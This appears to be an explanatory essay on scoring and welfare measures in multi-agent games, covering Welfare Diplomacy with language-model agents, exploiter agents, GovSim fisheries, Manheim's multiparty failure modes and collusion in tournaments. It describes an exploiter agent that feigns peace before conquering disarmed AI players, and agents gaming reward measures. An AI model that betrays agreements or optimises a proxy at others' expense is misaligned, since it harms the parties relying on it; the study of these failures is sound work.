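On the toy board, a player who has disarmed can rebuild only one unit at a time, because new units appear only on home centres and each player has one. Most powers on the real map have three. Consider a ten-year game on that map in which no one has any units, six players hold five centres each, and the seventh, who plays no part in this example, holds four. In the Winter of year 8, one player builds two units. In year 9, the player uses them to take one centre from each of two neighbours, then disbands them.

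| | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player who stays at peace, unharmed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Player who rearms | 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Victim who does nothing | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Victim who builds a unit and retakes the centre | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

The aggressor gains 2 points and the two victims together lose 4. A victim cannot respond before the Winter of year 9, when building a unit lowers its score by a point. Retaking the centre in year 10 only earns that point back. If both victims retook their centres, the aggressor would finish with 3 + 7 + 5 = 15 and would have gained nothing. The threat would be enough to deter the attack, but neither victim gains by carrying it out.

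A player who rearms in year 8 scores more than by staying at peace, and the victim no longer gains by retaliating. Rearming in year 9 is too late, because the player scores 3 and then 7, the same as staying at peace. A player who rearms in year 7 should expect retaliation, because a victim who retakes the centre holds it for two years and comes out a point ahead.

Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in their proofs, which is that a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat nobody would want to carry out. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that players be willing to follow their strategies even after somebody has cheated. The disarmament equilibria need not meet this requirement, because the punishers may do better by staying disarmed. The known end date creates this particular opportunity to cheat, and hiding the date is one possible remedy.

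In this example, the player's own points fail as a proxy because they reward the aggressor for the betrayal that the designers hoped to make unprofitable. The group's total falls, as it should, but only by the 2 points lost to the aggressor's two units, out of roughly 100 over the three years.

### What the models of 2023 scored

Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models: GPT-4 and its base version, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. In *self-play*, copies of one model control all seven countries. The games lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders. Each condition had only five runs because each game used more than three million tokens.

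Their group score was *root Nash welfare*. They divided each player's welfare points by the number of years, multiplied the seven results together and took the seventh root. A single player with no points brings the score down to zero. (This is only one way to combine the players' results, and others would rank some groups differently.) For an upper limit, they programmed a policy in which the players share out the neutral centres in the first year and disband at once. Six players then hold five centres and Italy holds four, which gives

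(5⁶ × 4)^(1/7) ≈ 4.84.

GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat a random policy, but many of the models only matched it or did worse. Most of the models nearly always issued legal orders, so formatting errors cannot explain much of the low scores. Llama 2 never captured a centre beyond its starting ones, and seemed to alternate between disbanding heavily and building again. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 reduced their armies steadily.

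Welfare was much lower when the models could not send messages, and it tended to rise with the number of message rounds. But Mukobi and colleagues report that GPT-4's copies hardly ever disputed a centre. In one exchange, Austria announced a move to Bulgaria, learned that Turkey wanted it too, and gave way. These games therefore barely tested the bargaining skills that the third criterion was meant to bring out.

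The instructions also explained the trade-off between soldiers and points and included a hint that, with strong peaceful alliances, "you might do well to actively disband some of your militaries". A model that disarms may therefore be following advice. Mukobi and colleagues tried eleven changes to the prompt, and their code includes one that removes the hint and another that renames the points "Oppression Points". They ran the full set only on Claude Instant, the weakest cooperator. Some changes raised its welfare, but never to the level of random play. A smaller set of changes left the welfare of larger models the same or lower.

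### One exploiter is enough

A group of trusting agents and a group of agents that can defend an agreement may get the same self-play score. To tell them apart, Mukobi and colleagues replaced one or two of the players with an *exploiter*. It combined GPT-4 with a program that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to play standard Diplomacy without messages, and it followed a fixed rule:

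1. Play as the GPT-4 agent until the other players have ten or fewer units between them or three years have passed, whichever comes first.
2. Then play as the conquest program.
3. Go back to the GPT-4 agent, which disarms and collects points, once an exploiter holds more than ten centres or two years remain.

They had first tried simply instructing language models to exploit the others, which worked much less well.

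*Exploitability* is how much a player or coalition can gain by departing from a given set of strategies. Mukobi and colleagues estimated it as

E = max over coalitions C of [ min over members i of C of ( uᵢ(C exploits) − uᵢ(nobody exploits) ) ],

where uᵢ is player i's welfare score. For each coalition, the formula takes the gain of the member who gained least, and it then reports the best coalition's result. If one pair of exploiters gains 6 and 1 and another pair gains 3 and 2, the answer is 2. A positive value means that at least one of the tested coalitions made every member better off. They tested five single countries and five pairs of countries that do not border each other.

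One exploiter was enough to profit at the others' expense. Two exploiters conquered more of the map but produced a lower exploitability score, because they had to share the territory and the formula counts only the less successful partner. The formula measures whether a coalition has a reason to form. Reading it as a measure of harm would be misleading, since the pair did more damage than the single exploiter.

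The estimate could be too high or too low. There was only one game for each coalition, compared with an average over five peaceful games, and taking the maximum of five single results favours the luckiest exploiter. A cleverer exploiter might have gained more, so an estimate of zero would not have proved that the agents were in equilibrium, although a true exploitability of zero for single players would. The transcripts show more clearly how the agents behaved.

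### Disarming beside an aggressor

In one game, Germany was the exploiter. By the spring of 1905 it had captured one of England's home centres, and England had no units left. In its private reasoning, England called it "heartening" that all the powers, including Germany, were putting welfare first. France, with one unit, hoped that Germany would keep its commitment to peace and ordered the unit to hold. By winter, Germany had taken home centres from both England and France. Austria disbanded its last unit, even though it had noted the aggression and admitted that disbanding was risky.

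In another game, where France and Russia were the exploiters, Russia captured every centre Turkey had. That winter, Turkey reasoned that it had "maximized my welfare points by disbanding all of my units". A country without centres earns no welfare points, so Turkey would earn none for the rest of the game unless it recovered a centre.

Turkey's welfare points correctly stopped rising when it lost its territory, and an agent that paid attention to them would have noticed the disaster. The proxy that failed was the group score from self-play. By that score, GPT-4 was the best cooperator of the six, but it could cooperate only with players as peaceful as itself. In the paper's theorem, high welfare depends on the ability to punish a cheat. GPT-4 reached fairly high welfare without that ability, and it never met a cheat in self-play.

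Austria also explained its decision by saying it was second on welfare points and needed to stay competitive with France, the leader. The prompt had told it to maximise its own points and not to try to have the most. If all the players cared about their rank, the game would become zero-sum again, because one player can rise only if another falls. Publishing a ranking of the seven players could lead human players to compete for rank too.

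### Farming points behind a stalemate line

Mukobi and colleagues also described the rules on several online Diplomacy forums and offered small prizes for the best comments. The players who replied had not tried the game, so their comments are predictions. One expected dull endings because of *stalemate lines*, defensive positions that no attacker can break through. A country could reach such a line, disband the units it did not need, ignore everyone else and "farm welfare points for the rest of the game".

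Suppose that France takes ten centres, needs only four units to defend them, and leaves four centres to each of the other six players, who have all disarmed. France scores 6 a year, more than the 5 it would get from a fair division, and it does so by conquest, without relying on anyone's promises. Its own score is clearly a poor guide to cooperation here. The group score is not much better, because root Nash welfare falls only from 4.84 under the fair division to 4.24. If the real games allow anything like this, a high group score could come from one well-defended country and six disarmed ones.

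The forum players thought it extremely unlikely that all seven would make an early agreement and keep it. They expected people to build up forces as in the standard game, cooperate more in the middle years and disband many units at the end, with some late betrayals. GPT-4's copies instead began to disarm in the first winter or soon afterwards, and in the five games that Mukobi and colleagues examined, they never rearmed or considered an attack. If the forum players are right about skilled play, GPT-4 got some of its welfare points because it didn't look for the moves a strong player would. Strong human players might well score lower as a group and be much harder to exploit.

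### Counting stolen centres

Mukobi and colleagues used two measures to check that the new rules reduce conflict. The first was the number of *stolen* centres, meaning those that passed from one player to another. GPT-4's copies stole far fewer in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. This measure also counts centres that players gave away in trades, but they found that the models did not seem to give centres away. The second measure was the number of times several units tried to enter the same province. It also counts cases where a player's own units collide by mistake, but they found that most clashes involving the better models were between different players.

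The counts are therefore probably accurate for these games. They would become less reliable if someone trained agents to keep them low, because a player can threaten a neighbour into submission without capturing anything. A low count also doesn't show whether the players would defend the peace if someone tried to break it.

The comparison between the two games also cannot separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of the hint about disbanding. That hint was in the instructions specific to Welfare Diplomacy, which agents in the standard game did not receive. Copies of GPT-4 also fought much less in the standard game than human players typically do.

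### Later uses of the game

Two later projects have used Welfare Diplomacy with newer models, although neither was meant to repeat the exploiter test. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a set of six strategy games for comparing models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its strategic planning score counts both the number of centres a model controls and its welfare. Welfare points already include centres, so territory counts twice. The player who rearms in year 8 does better on both measures, finishing with seven centres instead of five and 17 points instead of 15 over the last three years. The published planning scores also combine Diplomacy with StarCraft II, Civilization and Stratego, so Gemini 1.5 Flash's top score of 72.9 out of 100 does not show whether it played Diplomacy well.

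*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used the game to study translation errors. Seven copies of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, played four-year games with five rounds of messages per phase. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey wrote in English, while Germany, France and Austria wrote in German, French or Arabic. One of five translation models translated messages between the two groups. Each combination of language and translator was run five times, for a total of 75 games. As in 2023, the players needed to communicate to do well, and random text did not substitute for real messages.

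Mean and Nash welfare stayed fairly stable across languages and translators, while the numbers of failed orders and contested provinces varied more. Some translators occasionally turned "disarmament" into "armament", 46 times in all. Games with more of these errors tended to have more failed orders (a correlation of 0.32) and more conflicts (0.34), but the correlations with mean and Nash welfare were close to zero (−0.04 and −0.03). The first two correlations are modest, and a translator that makes this mistake probably makes others, so they do not show that the mistranslated word caused the failed orders or conflicts.

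Still, the result fits the scoring rule. Two armies that collide over a province lower their owners' scores no more than two armies that stay at home, and the mean does not change when a centre changes hands. The group score may therefore remain steady while relations between the players get worse. Mohammed and colleagues could see the difference because they reported conflicts and failed orders alongside welfare. Neither their four measures nor the Diplomacy measures that Tang and colleagues list include exploitability, so the finding that a single aggressor can gain still rests on results from the 2023 version of GPT-4.

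## Combining players' results into one welfare figure

Welfare Diplomacy gives each player a separate total, so comparing whole groups requires combining seven totals into one figure. Mukobi and colleagues chose root Nash welfare. Other researchers add up the players' results, take the lowest, or measure how equal they are.

### Six formulas and three outcomes

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the results of n players, and let S be their sum. The common measures are:

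- Sum: S = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
- Minimum: the lowest of the x's.
- Nash welfare: (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ), where dᵢ is player i's baseline, often what the player would get if the group failed to agree. Root Nash welfare is the n-th root of this product.
- Equality: 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2nS).
- Rescaled equality: 1 − G × n / (n − 1).
- Equality times productivity: rescaled equality × S.

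The Gini coefficient compares the gaps between players' results with the total. For results of 12, 5, 4 and 1, the gaps are 7, 8, 11, 1, 4 and 3, which add up to 34. The double sum counts each pair twice, so G = 68 / (2 × 4 × 22) = 0.39. With four players, G cannot exceed 0.75 even if one player has everything, so 1 − G never falls below 0.25. Rescaling makes the measure run from 0 to 1.

The table applies each formula to four outcomes for four players. In the fourth outcome, all players are equally badly off. All Nash baselines are zero.

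| Measure | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 12, 5, 4, 1 | 30, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 22 | 32 | 4 |
| Minimum | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Root Nash welfare | 5 | 3.94 | 0 | 1 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Rescaled equality | 1 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Equality × productivity | 20 | 10.7 | 2 | 4 |

Only the sum puts (30, 1, 1, 0) first. Every other measure puts it last.

The sum, Nash welfare and the minimum belong to one family, *α-fair* welfare:

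W = Σ xᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log xᵢ when α = 1.

Setting α to 0 gives the sum. Setting it to 1 ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does with zero baselines, and very large values come close to ranking them by the minimum. Among the first three outcomes, the equal division ranks first once α reaches about one third. Adding up the results is therefore also a choice about fairness, and a fairly small increase in α reverses the ranking.

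### Raising the figure without helping the group

A group can raise its total by sacrificing a player. Moving from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (12, 5, 4, 1) adds 2 points to the total, but the fourth player loses 4 of their 5. This would matter less if the players could share points afterwards, since an equal split of the 22 points would give everyone 5.5. In Welfare Diplomacy, players can hand over centres but not points they have already earned.

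The minimum has the opposite fault, because it ignores everyone but the worst-off player. Both (5, 5, 5, 5) and (30, 30, 30, 5) score 5. But it suits games in which the weakest contribution determines what everyone gets. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of language models that break public promises, uses the minimum for such a game and total contributions for a public-goods game. For a shared resource, it uses a yes-or-no test of whether the group's total take stays within a limit. The choice of measure affects which lies count as antisocial. Under the yes-or-no test, for example, a player who takes far more than promised counts as harmless if the group stays within the limit.

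An equality score can rise when players lose points and nobody gains. If the players at (12, 5, 4, 1) destroy everything above 1 point each, equality rises from 0.61 to 1, but the poorest player is no better off. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports a similar pattern in pairs of identical language-model agents that played ten rounds of a game in which each could cooperate or defect. Equality was high when both agents cooperated or both defected, and lower when one exploited the other. Inequality within a pair correlated strongly with one-sided exploitation (0.90), so equality was a good sign that neither agent was being exploited, but it did little to show whether the pair was doing well.

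Nash welfare depends on its baselines. With baselines of zero, the products for (5, 5, 5, 5) and (12, 5, 4, 1) are 625 and 240. If the first player could get 4 points without any agreement and the others nothing, the products become 1 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and 8 × 5 × 4 × 1 = 160, and the ranking reverses. If the group had 20 points to divide freely, the division with the highest Nash welfare would shift from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (8, 4, 4, 4). A player who can improve their own fallback, perhaps by arming before the talks, can thus justify a larger share as better for the group. Mukobi and colleagues avoided this by setting every baseline to zero, but then the measure ignores real differences in what the countries could achieve alone.

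Nash welfare is also the same for (30, 1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), because a single zero makes the product zero. Giving the last player in the first distribution one point would raise root Nash welfare from 0 to 2.34, although the distribution would hardly change.

Mukobi and colleagues mention a useful test for a welfare measure, which is whether it rises whenever at least one player gains and nobody loses. The sum always passes, and Nash welfare passes as long as every player is above their baseline. The minimum and equality fail because moving from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (9, 5, 5, 5) leaves the minimum unchanged and lowers equality.

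### Equality times productivity

Multiplying equality by the total seems to discourage both kinds of abuse, because concentrating the points lowers equality and destroying them lowers the total. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used this product to train a program, called the planner, that sets taxes. In their simulated economy, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. The planner chooses the tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is divided equally among the agents. Each agent learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with coins and falls with labour, while the planner learns to raise social welfare.

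Writing the product out shows what the planner's reward consists of. Rescaled equality times S equals S minus the sum of the gaps between pairs, divided by n − 1. For four players, this simplifies to

0 × richest + ⅔ × second + 1⅓ × third + 2 × poorest.

The richest player's points do not affect the score. The outcome (12, 5, 4, 1) scores 10.7, and so does (5, 5, 4, 1), which has 7 fewer points. The planner gains from a higher top income only if some of the money reaches other agents through taxes or trade. With the unscaled version of equality, the weights from richest to poorest would be ¼, ¾, 1¼ and 1¾, so losing those 7 points would lower the score. A government concerned mainly with the poor might welcome the zero weight, but few readers would expect it from a measure with "productivity" in its name. Productivity here is the sum of the agents' coins, so the product also leaves out the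 labour that went into earning them.

Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second objective, an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to agents with fewer coins and, unlike the first objective, subtracts labour. They compared the planner with the Saez tax, a formula from economic theory, and with a simplified version of the US federal income tax. With four agents, the planner beat the Saez tax by over 12 percent on equality times productivity and over 8 percent on weighted utility. The ranking of the two conventional taxes depended on the objective. The Saez tax always did better than the federal tax on weighted utility but often did worse on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. An earlier paper on the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports that results also differed by objective in an experiment with human participants. The planner's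 policy did about as well as the Saez tax on the equality-productivity trade-off and better on weighted welfare.

A benchmark from Tencent gives a clearer warning about products. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, asked language models to distribute tasks among 12 smaller models of differing ability. They scored each allocator by multiplying 1 − G, calculated from how many tasks each recipient got, by the return on investment (successes divided by costs). They argue that multiplication prevents an allocator from scoring well by pursuing one objective at the complete expense of the other. Their own results suggest otherwise:

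| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task to whoever has had fewest | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Favour recipients with the highest return | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| Best language model (DeepSeek-V3-0324) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Choose among the six with the highest return | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

Both one-sided rules beat all 20 language models, random choice beat 15 of them, and the rule that Shi and colleagues designed as a compromise came last. An extreme strategy lowers the product only if the neglected factor falls proportionally more than the other rises. The rule that favours high returns had less than half the fairness of the best model but more than twice its return. A score of about 30 could therefore come from a balanced allocator or a very unequal one, and readers need the separate fairness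 and return columns to tell which.

### Welfare share

A *welfare share* is one player's welfare divided by the total, xᵢ / S. It describes a player's position within the group and can show who dominates, but it becomes harmful when players try to maximise it.

Suppose four players start with welfare (5, 5, 5, 5), and the first finds a way to reduce the others to 3 each. The first player's share of the total rises from 25 percent to 5/14, or 35.7 percent, even though their own welfare has not changed and the total has fallen from 20 to 14. The first player may even accept a loss, because at (4, 2, 2, 2) their share is 40 percent, although everyone is worse off than at the start. A player's share rises whenever the others' combined welfare falls by a larger percentage than that player's own.

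In Welfare Diplomacy, a player can do this easily, without anyone capturing a centre. If four players each have five centres and no units, one of them could build a unit and place it where it threatens the other three. If each of those three builds two units in response, the yearly scores are 4, 3, 3 and 3. The first player has lost a point, but their share of the total has risen from 25 to 30.8 percent.

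Shares also give players no reason to cooperate as a whole group. If all four players went from 5 points to 8, each share would still be 25 percent. Because shares always add up to 100 percent, scoring by share turns a general-sum game into a zero-sum one. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) notes that replacing the payoffs in any symmetric two-player game with the difference between them also produces a zero-sum game.

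### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, doubted that any single number could describe a group with mixed incentives. Their agents collect apples on a shared map. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. An agent can also hit another with a beam that removes it from the game for 25 time steps. Perolat and colleagues reported four measures for each episode of T = 1,000 steps:

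- *Efficiency* is the sum of all agents' rewards divided by T.
- *Equality* is 1 − G, calculated from each agent's total reward.
- *Sustainability* is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards.
- *Peace* is the average number of agents in play at each step, rather than serving a time-out.

The last two need a record of events during the game, so they cannot be calculated from final results such as (12, 5, 4, 1).

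At first, the agents moved at random and left plenty of apples to regrow. After about 900 episodes, they had learned to harvest so fast that they destroyed the stock, and at the low point they collected less than half as much as they had at first. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels, while peace declined. The agents had learned to knock one another out of the game with a beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time and let the apples regrow. With the beam disabled, they learned much less sustainable behaviour. A designer who looked only at efficiency would have seen the recovery but might not have guessed that fighting had caused it.

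These agents learned only from the apples they collected themselves. Perolat and colleagues used the four measures to report what happened, so the agents had no incentive to manipulate them. Sustainability would be easy to abuse as a reward. Agents that harvest steadily collect their apples at step 500 on average, while agents that wait until the last ten steps and then collect every apple would average about 995, nearly the maximum. Developers can also put optimisation pressure on a measure that agents never see, by using it to choose which agents to keep.

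### Language-model agents and the shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) adapted this approach to language models in a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known version, agents fish from a shared lake for up to 12 months and talk between harvests. The fish stock collapses if they take too much. The measures include how long the resource survives, each agent's total gain, equality, over-usage (the percentage of harvests above the sustainable limit), and efficiency (how close the group comes to the largest harvest it could sustain).

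Later studies have found that these measures can diverge. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Each copy could take up to $30 a round, and whatever remained doubled, up to a limit of $120. Borah treats higher total payoff and higher efficiency as better, but in the version where all four copies had equal power, GPT-4o had the higher total payoff (1,052, against 925 for GPT-5) and GPT-5 had the higher efficiency (a perfect 1.000, against 0.809 for GPT-4o).

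The payoff formula explains the disagreement. A dollar taken from the pool pays the taker a third of a dollar, while a dollar left in it pays each of the four agents a quarter, so the group earns three times as much from money it leaves. If the agents take $60 every round, the pool always refills, efficiency is 1, and the total payoff is 960. If they take nothing, efficiency is 0 and the total payoff is 1,440, the highest possible. As long as the pool refills each round, raising one measure must lower the other. Borah adapted efficiency from GovSim, where, unlike in the new game, agents benefit only from what they catch, so taking less than the lake can sustain is a waste.

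Borah also tested versions with a "king", who moves last and may take everything the others leave. The survival rate was 72.7 percent lower on average than in the game among equals, but equality was only 14.6 percent lower. Equality compares the agents' payoffs with one another, so it can stay fairly high when a pool collapses early and everyone ends up with little.

Survival time and average catch can suggest near-perfect cooperation even when agents overfish and share the catch unequally. *Kant-Q* (2026) tested small learning programs, rather than language models, in a simplified GovSim fishery. One group kept the lake alive for all 12 months and caught an average of 113 tons per agent, out of a possible 120. But equality was only 0.70, and the agents exceeded their sustainable share in 16 percent of their monthly harvests.

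The definition of "efficiency" can differ between studies. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) defines it as the actual harvest divided by the best sustainable harvest, averaged over all rounds. A value above 1 in any round means the group over-harvested in that round. But a group that took twice the best sustainable harvest for the first half of the rounds, destroyed the resource and then took nothing would average exactly 1, the same as a perfectly managed group. The study also reports survival time, which would distinguish the two groups.

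### One number or several

Standard reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise, whether each agent receives its own reward or the whole group shares one. A single number also makes large comparisons easier to read. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents whether they liked, trusted or were influenced by one another, and varied these relationships across four models and several network shapes. They combined five GovSim measures into one weighted score, giving most weight to survival time, survival rate and low over-usage. The score was higher with wholly positive relationships than with wholly negative ones in most of their three-agent comparisons, and clearly higher in 10 out of 12.

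Such a score emphasises survival more than its weights suggest. Survival rate is the proportion of runs that reach the maximum survival time, so including both survival rate and survival time counts much the same success twice. Equality has less influence, and a run in which the lake lasts 12 months could still score well despite an unequal division. The score is reasonable for studying whether groups sustain a resource, but it would be a poor way to find the fairest group.

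Reporting several measures makes such trade-offs visible. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents trained on α-fair objectives generally shared apples more equally as α increased. On one map, the algorithm FMAPPO collected more apples than FHAPPO, but FHAPPO produced less inequality. Choosing between them requires deciding how many apples a more equal division is worth. Even several measures can all miss the same problem. For example, two agents may collect equal rewards although only one did the work that made the rewards possible. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) therefore measures agents' rewards, the labour they put into the public good, and how unevenly they divide that labour.

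With a long list of measures, a researcher can also emphasise whichever one favours their own system. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the main measure before seeing the results. If they also publish every player's result, readers who prefer a different measure can calculate it. For a game with four or seven players, this adds only one line to a table.

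## How players exploit a score together or against one another

Publishing every player's result helps readers judge a welfare figure unless the players arranged those results among themselves. Players acting together can ruin a designer's goal even when no single player could. Under some rules, a player does best by losing, and players can also pass points to a friend or decide which of their rivals wins.

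### Manheim's five failure modes

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) sorts the failures that need more than one agent into five kinds. In each, an agent that could have done well does badly because of what other agents do, whether or not anyone means harm.

*Accidental steering* occurs when several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In Manheim's threshold model, each agent i controls a quantity xᵢ and uses it as a metric, but the goal depends on the total:

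Mᵢ = xᵢ

Gᵢ = a + Σx, if Σx ≤ T

Gᵢ = a − Σx, if Σx > T

Here a is a constant, Σx is the sum of all the agents' quantities, and T is the threshold. Suppose five fishing fleets share a goal with a = 10 and T = 100. If each lands 20 tonnes, the total is 100 and G is 110 for everyone. If one fleet then lands 21 tonnes, its metric rises by 1, but G drops to 10 − 101 = −91 for all five.

Below the threshold, every extra tonne raises both the metric and the goal, so the fleets' past records contain no warning. If no fleet can land more than 40 tonnes, none of them could have caused the collapse alone, or found the threshold by experimenting alone. The agents in the model want the same thing and would stop at T, but they cannot see the total catch. Publishing it would give them the information they lack. In the usual account of overfishing, by contrast, each fleet takes too much because the others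 bear most of the harm. Manheim notes that real fishing groups are usually selfish too, so a published total might not be enough for them.

In Manheim's simplest real example, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

*Coordination failure* occurs when agents clash although their goals are compatible. In Manheim's model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, and each receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. Suppose four laboratories have 10 units of money each. If they all bid 1, each gets a quarter of the resource and has 9 units left to use it. If they all bid 5, each still gets a quarter but has only 5 units left. Manheim compares this with scientists who spend so much effort winning grants that they do less research. Neighbours in Welfare Diplomacy who build armies against one another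 waste points in the same way.

The other three kinds involve an opponent who exploits a victim. In *adversarial optimisation*, the opponent uses its understanding of how the victim makes choices. A chess program, for example, may learn which openings a particular rival plays worst. In one of Manheim's toy models, the victim chooses by a noisy measurement, and the opponent favours cases where the noise is large. The opponent deliberately worsens regressional Goodhart this way, because the victim then picks high readings that are due in large part to error.

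In *input spoofing and filtering*, an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. For example, a seller can post fake reviews or discourage unhappy customers from leaving real ones. In *goal co-option*, the opponent controls the system that the victim runs on and can directly change the victim's reward function, training labels or output.

These categories are a useful checklist, but Manheim supports them with toy models and examples rather than measurements, so they don't show how common each failure is. Manheim also says that the examples mostly involve two parties, and that the list leaves out cases where agents coordinate to manipulate a system. Tournament organisers have to worry about such coordination.

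### A gift of three centres

Suppose a game scored by sum-of-squares stands at 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres with one move left. The leader and the player with 4 centres are friends. The player with 4 centres leaves three of them undefended, and the leader takes them.

| Final centres | Leader (%) | Smallest player (%) | The two together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-10-8-4 | 44.4 | 4.9 | 49.4 |
| 15-10-8-1 | 57.7 | 0.3 | 57.9 |

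The pair hold 16 centres before and after the gift, but their joint share rises by more than 8 percentage points. The other two players, who had no part in the gift, lose what the pair gain. The share of the player with 10 centres falls from 30.9 to 25.6 percent, and the share of the player with 8 falls from 19.8 to 16.4 percent.

The gift raises the pair's combined score because squaring is *convex*, meaning that each additional centre adds more than the one before. The leader's square rises by 81, from 144 to 225, while the smallest player's falls by only 15, from 16 to 1. ManorCon scoring has the same weakness in a milder form, and would raise the pair's total from 44.8 to 50.5 points. Under proportional scoring, they would have 16/34, or 47.1 percent, with or without the gift. A concave formula, such as the square root of the centre count, would reverse the incentive, and the pair would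 gain if the leader gave centres to the smaller player.

The smallest player loses 4.7 points by making the gift, so it makes no sense within a single game. But if the friends swap roles in another game with the same position, each averages 29.0 percent over the two games instead of 24.7, without having to play any better. An organiser who looks at one board at a time will only see a bad defence.

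In *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments*, Townsend proposed the 18-centre cap partly because of last-move gifts like this one, and partly because players who were certain to win delayed the end of the game while they looked for more centres.

The cap would not affect a leader who goes from 12 centres to 15. The rest of Townsend's formula helps here because it gives one point per centre plus an equal bonus to everyone in a draw. With 22 bonus points each for a four-way draw, the friends would have 60 points between them before and after the gift. But the leader would still go from 34 to 37, which might be enough for a trophy. A linear score prevents a pair from raising their combined total by passing centres between them, but one player can still sacrifice a result for the other.

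### Kingmaking

A *kingmaker* is a player who can no longer win but can decide who does. In *How to Play Diplomacy (part 3)*, Baines lists kingmakers among the usual reasons a player wins Diplomacy outright, along with players who blunder on and players too stubborn to unite against the leader.

Scores often leave kingmakers with very little at stake. In a sum-of-squares game with centres split 17, 16 and 1, the leader gets 52.9 percent and the smallest player 0.2 percent if the smallest player holds out until time is called. If the smallest player lets the leader take that last centre, the leader wins outright and gets 100 percent. The choice changes the leader's score by 47 points but the smallest player's by only 0.2. A small grudge against the player on 16, or the promise of a favour in another game, could easily outweigh those 0.2 points.

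In 1974, Calhamer complained about scoring rules that rewarded a strong second place even when another player won, as webDiplomacy's points-per-supply-centre formula later did. As Baines recounts, he pointed out that the leader could offer the runner-up second place in return for help winning. He also thought the last attempt to contain a leader was one of the most exciting parts of the game, because players who had been fighting each other had to form a line and expose their territory to one another. Rewarding second place gives the runner-up, one of the most important defenders, a reason not to join.

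Not all kingmaking is a fault in the measurement. Persuading a beaten player to help you is a large part of Diplomacy, and a leader who has treated a small neighbour well may have earned the last centre. But if the two are friends, or one owes the other a favour from an earlier game, the result is poor evidence of negotiating skill. Baines classes such outside influences as "meta-gaming". The orders could be identical in both cases, so no formula based on final centres can distinguish them.

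### When losing pays

*Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013) describes a 1994 Caribbean Cup qualifying match in which Barbados had to beat Grenada by at least two goals, or Grenada would advance. A draw after 90 minutes led to extra time, in which the first goal ended the match and, unusually, counted as two. Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. At 2–1, Barbados had two ways to get the margin it needed. It could score a third goal against a packed defence in the last few minutes, or it could put the ball into its own net, make the score 2–2, and have another 30 minutes to score a goal worth two.

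Barbados scored the own goal. Grenada then realised that a goal at either end would put it through, because it would still advance if it lost by one. Barbados therefore had to defend both nets until the 90 minutes were up. It scored in extra time and advanced with a 4–2 win. The organisers dropped the rule after the tournament.

The badminton players at the 2012 Olympics had a less direct reason to lose. The women's doubles had a new group stage, and two pairs from each group went on to the knockout rounds. According to the BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012), Yu Yang and Wang Xiaoli of China and their South Korean opponents had already qualified when they met, and knew the winners would face another strong Chinese pair, Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei. If Yu and Wang lost, the two Chinese pairs could meet only in the final, so China could still win both gold and silver. The South Koreans did not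 want to win either. The longest rally of the first game lasted four shots, and South Korea won 21–14, 21–11 in 23 minutes.

That result gave the players in a later match a reason to lose too, since the winners of their group would now face Yu and Wang. Another South Korean pair won that match against Indonesia 18–21, 21–14, 21–12, in a similar atmosphere. The Badminton World Federation disqualified all eight players and gave their places to the pairs who had finished third and fourth in those groups.

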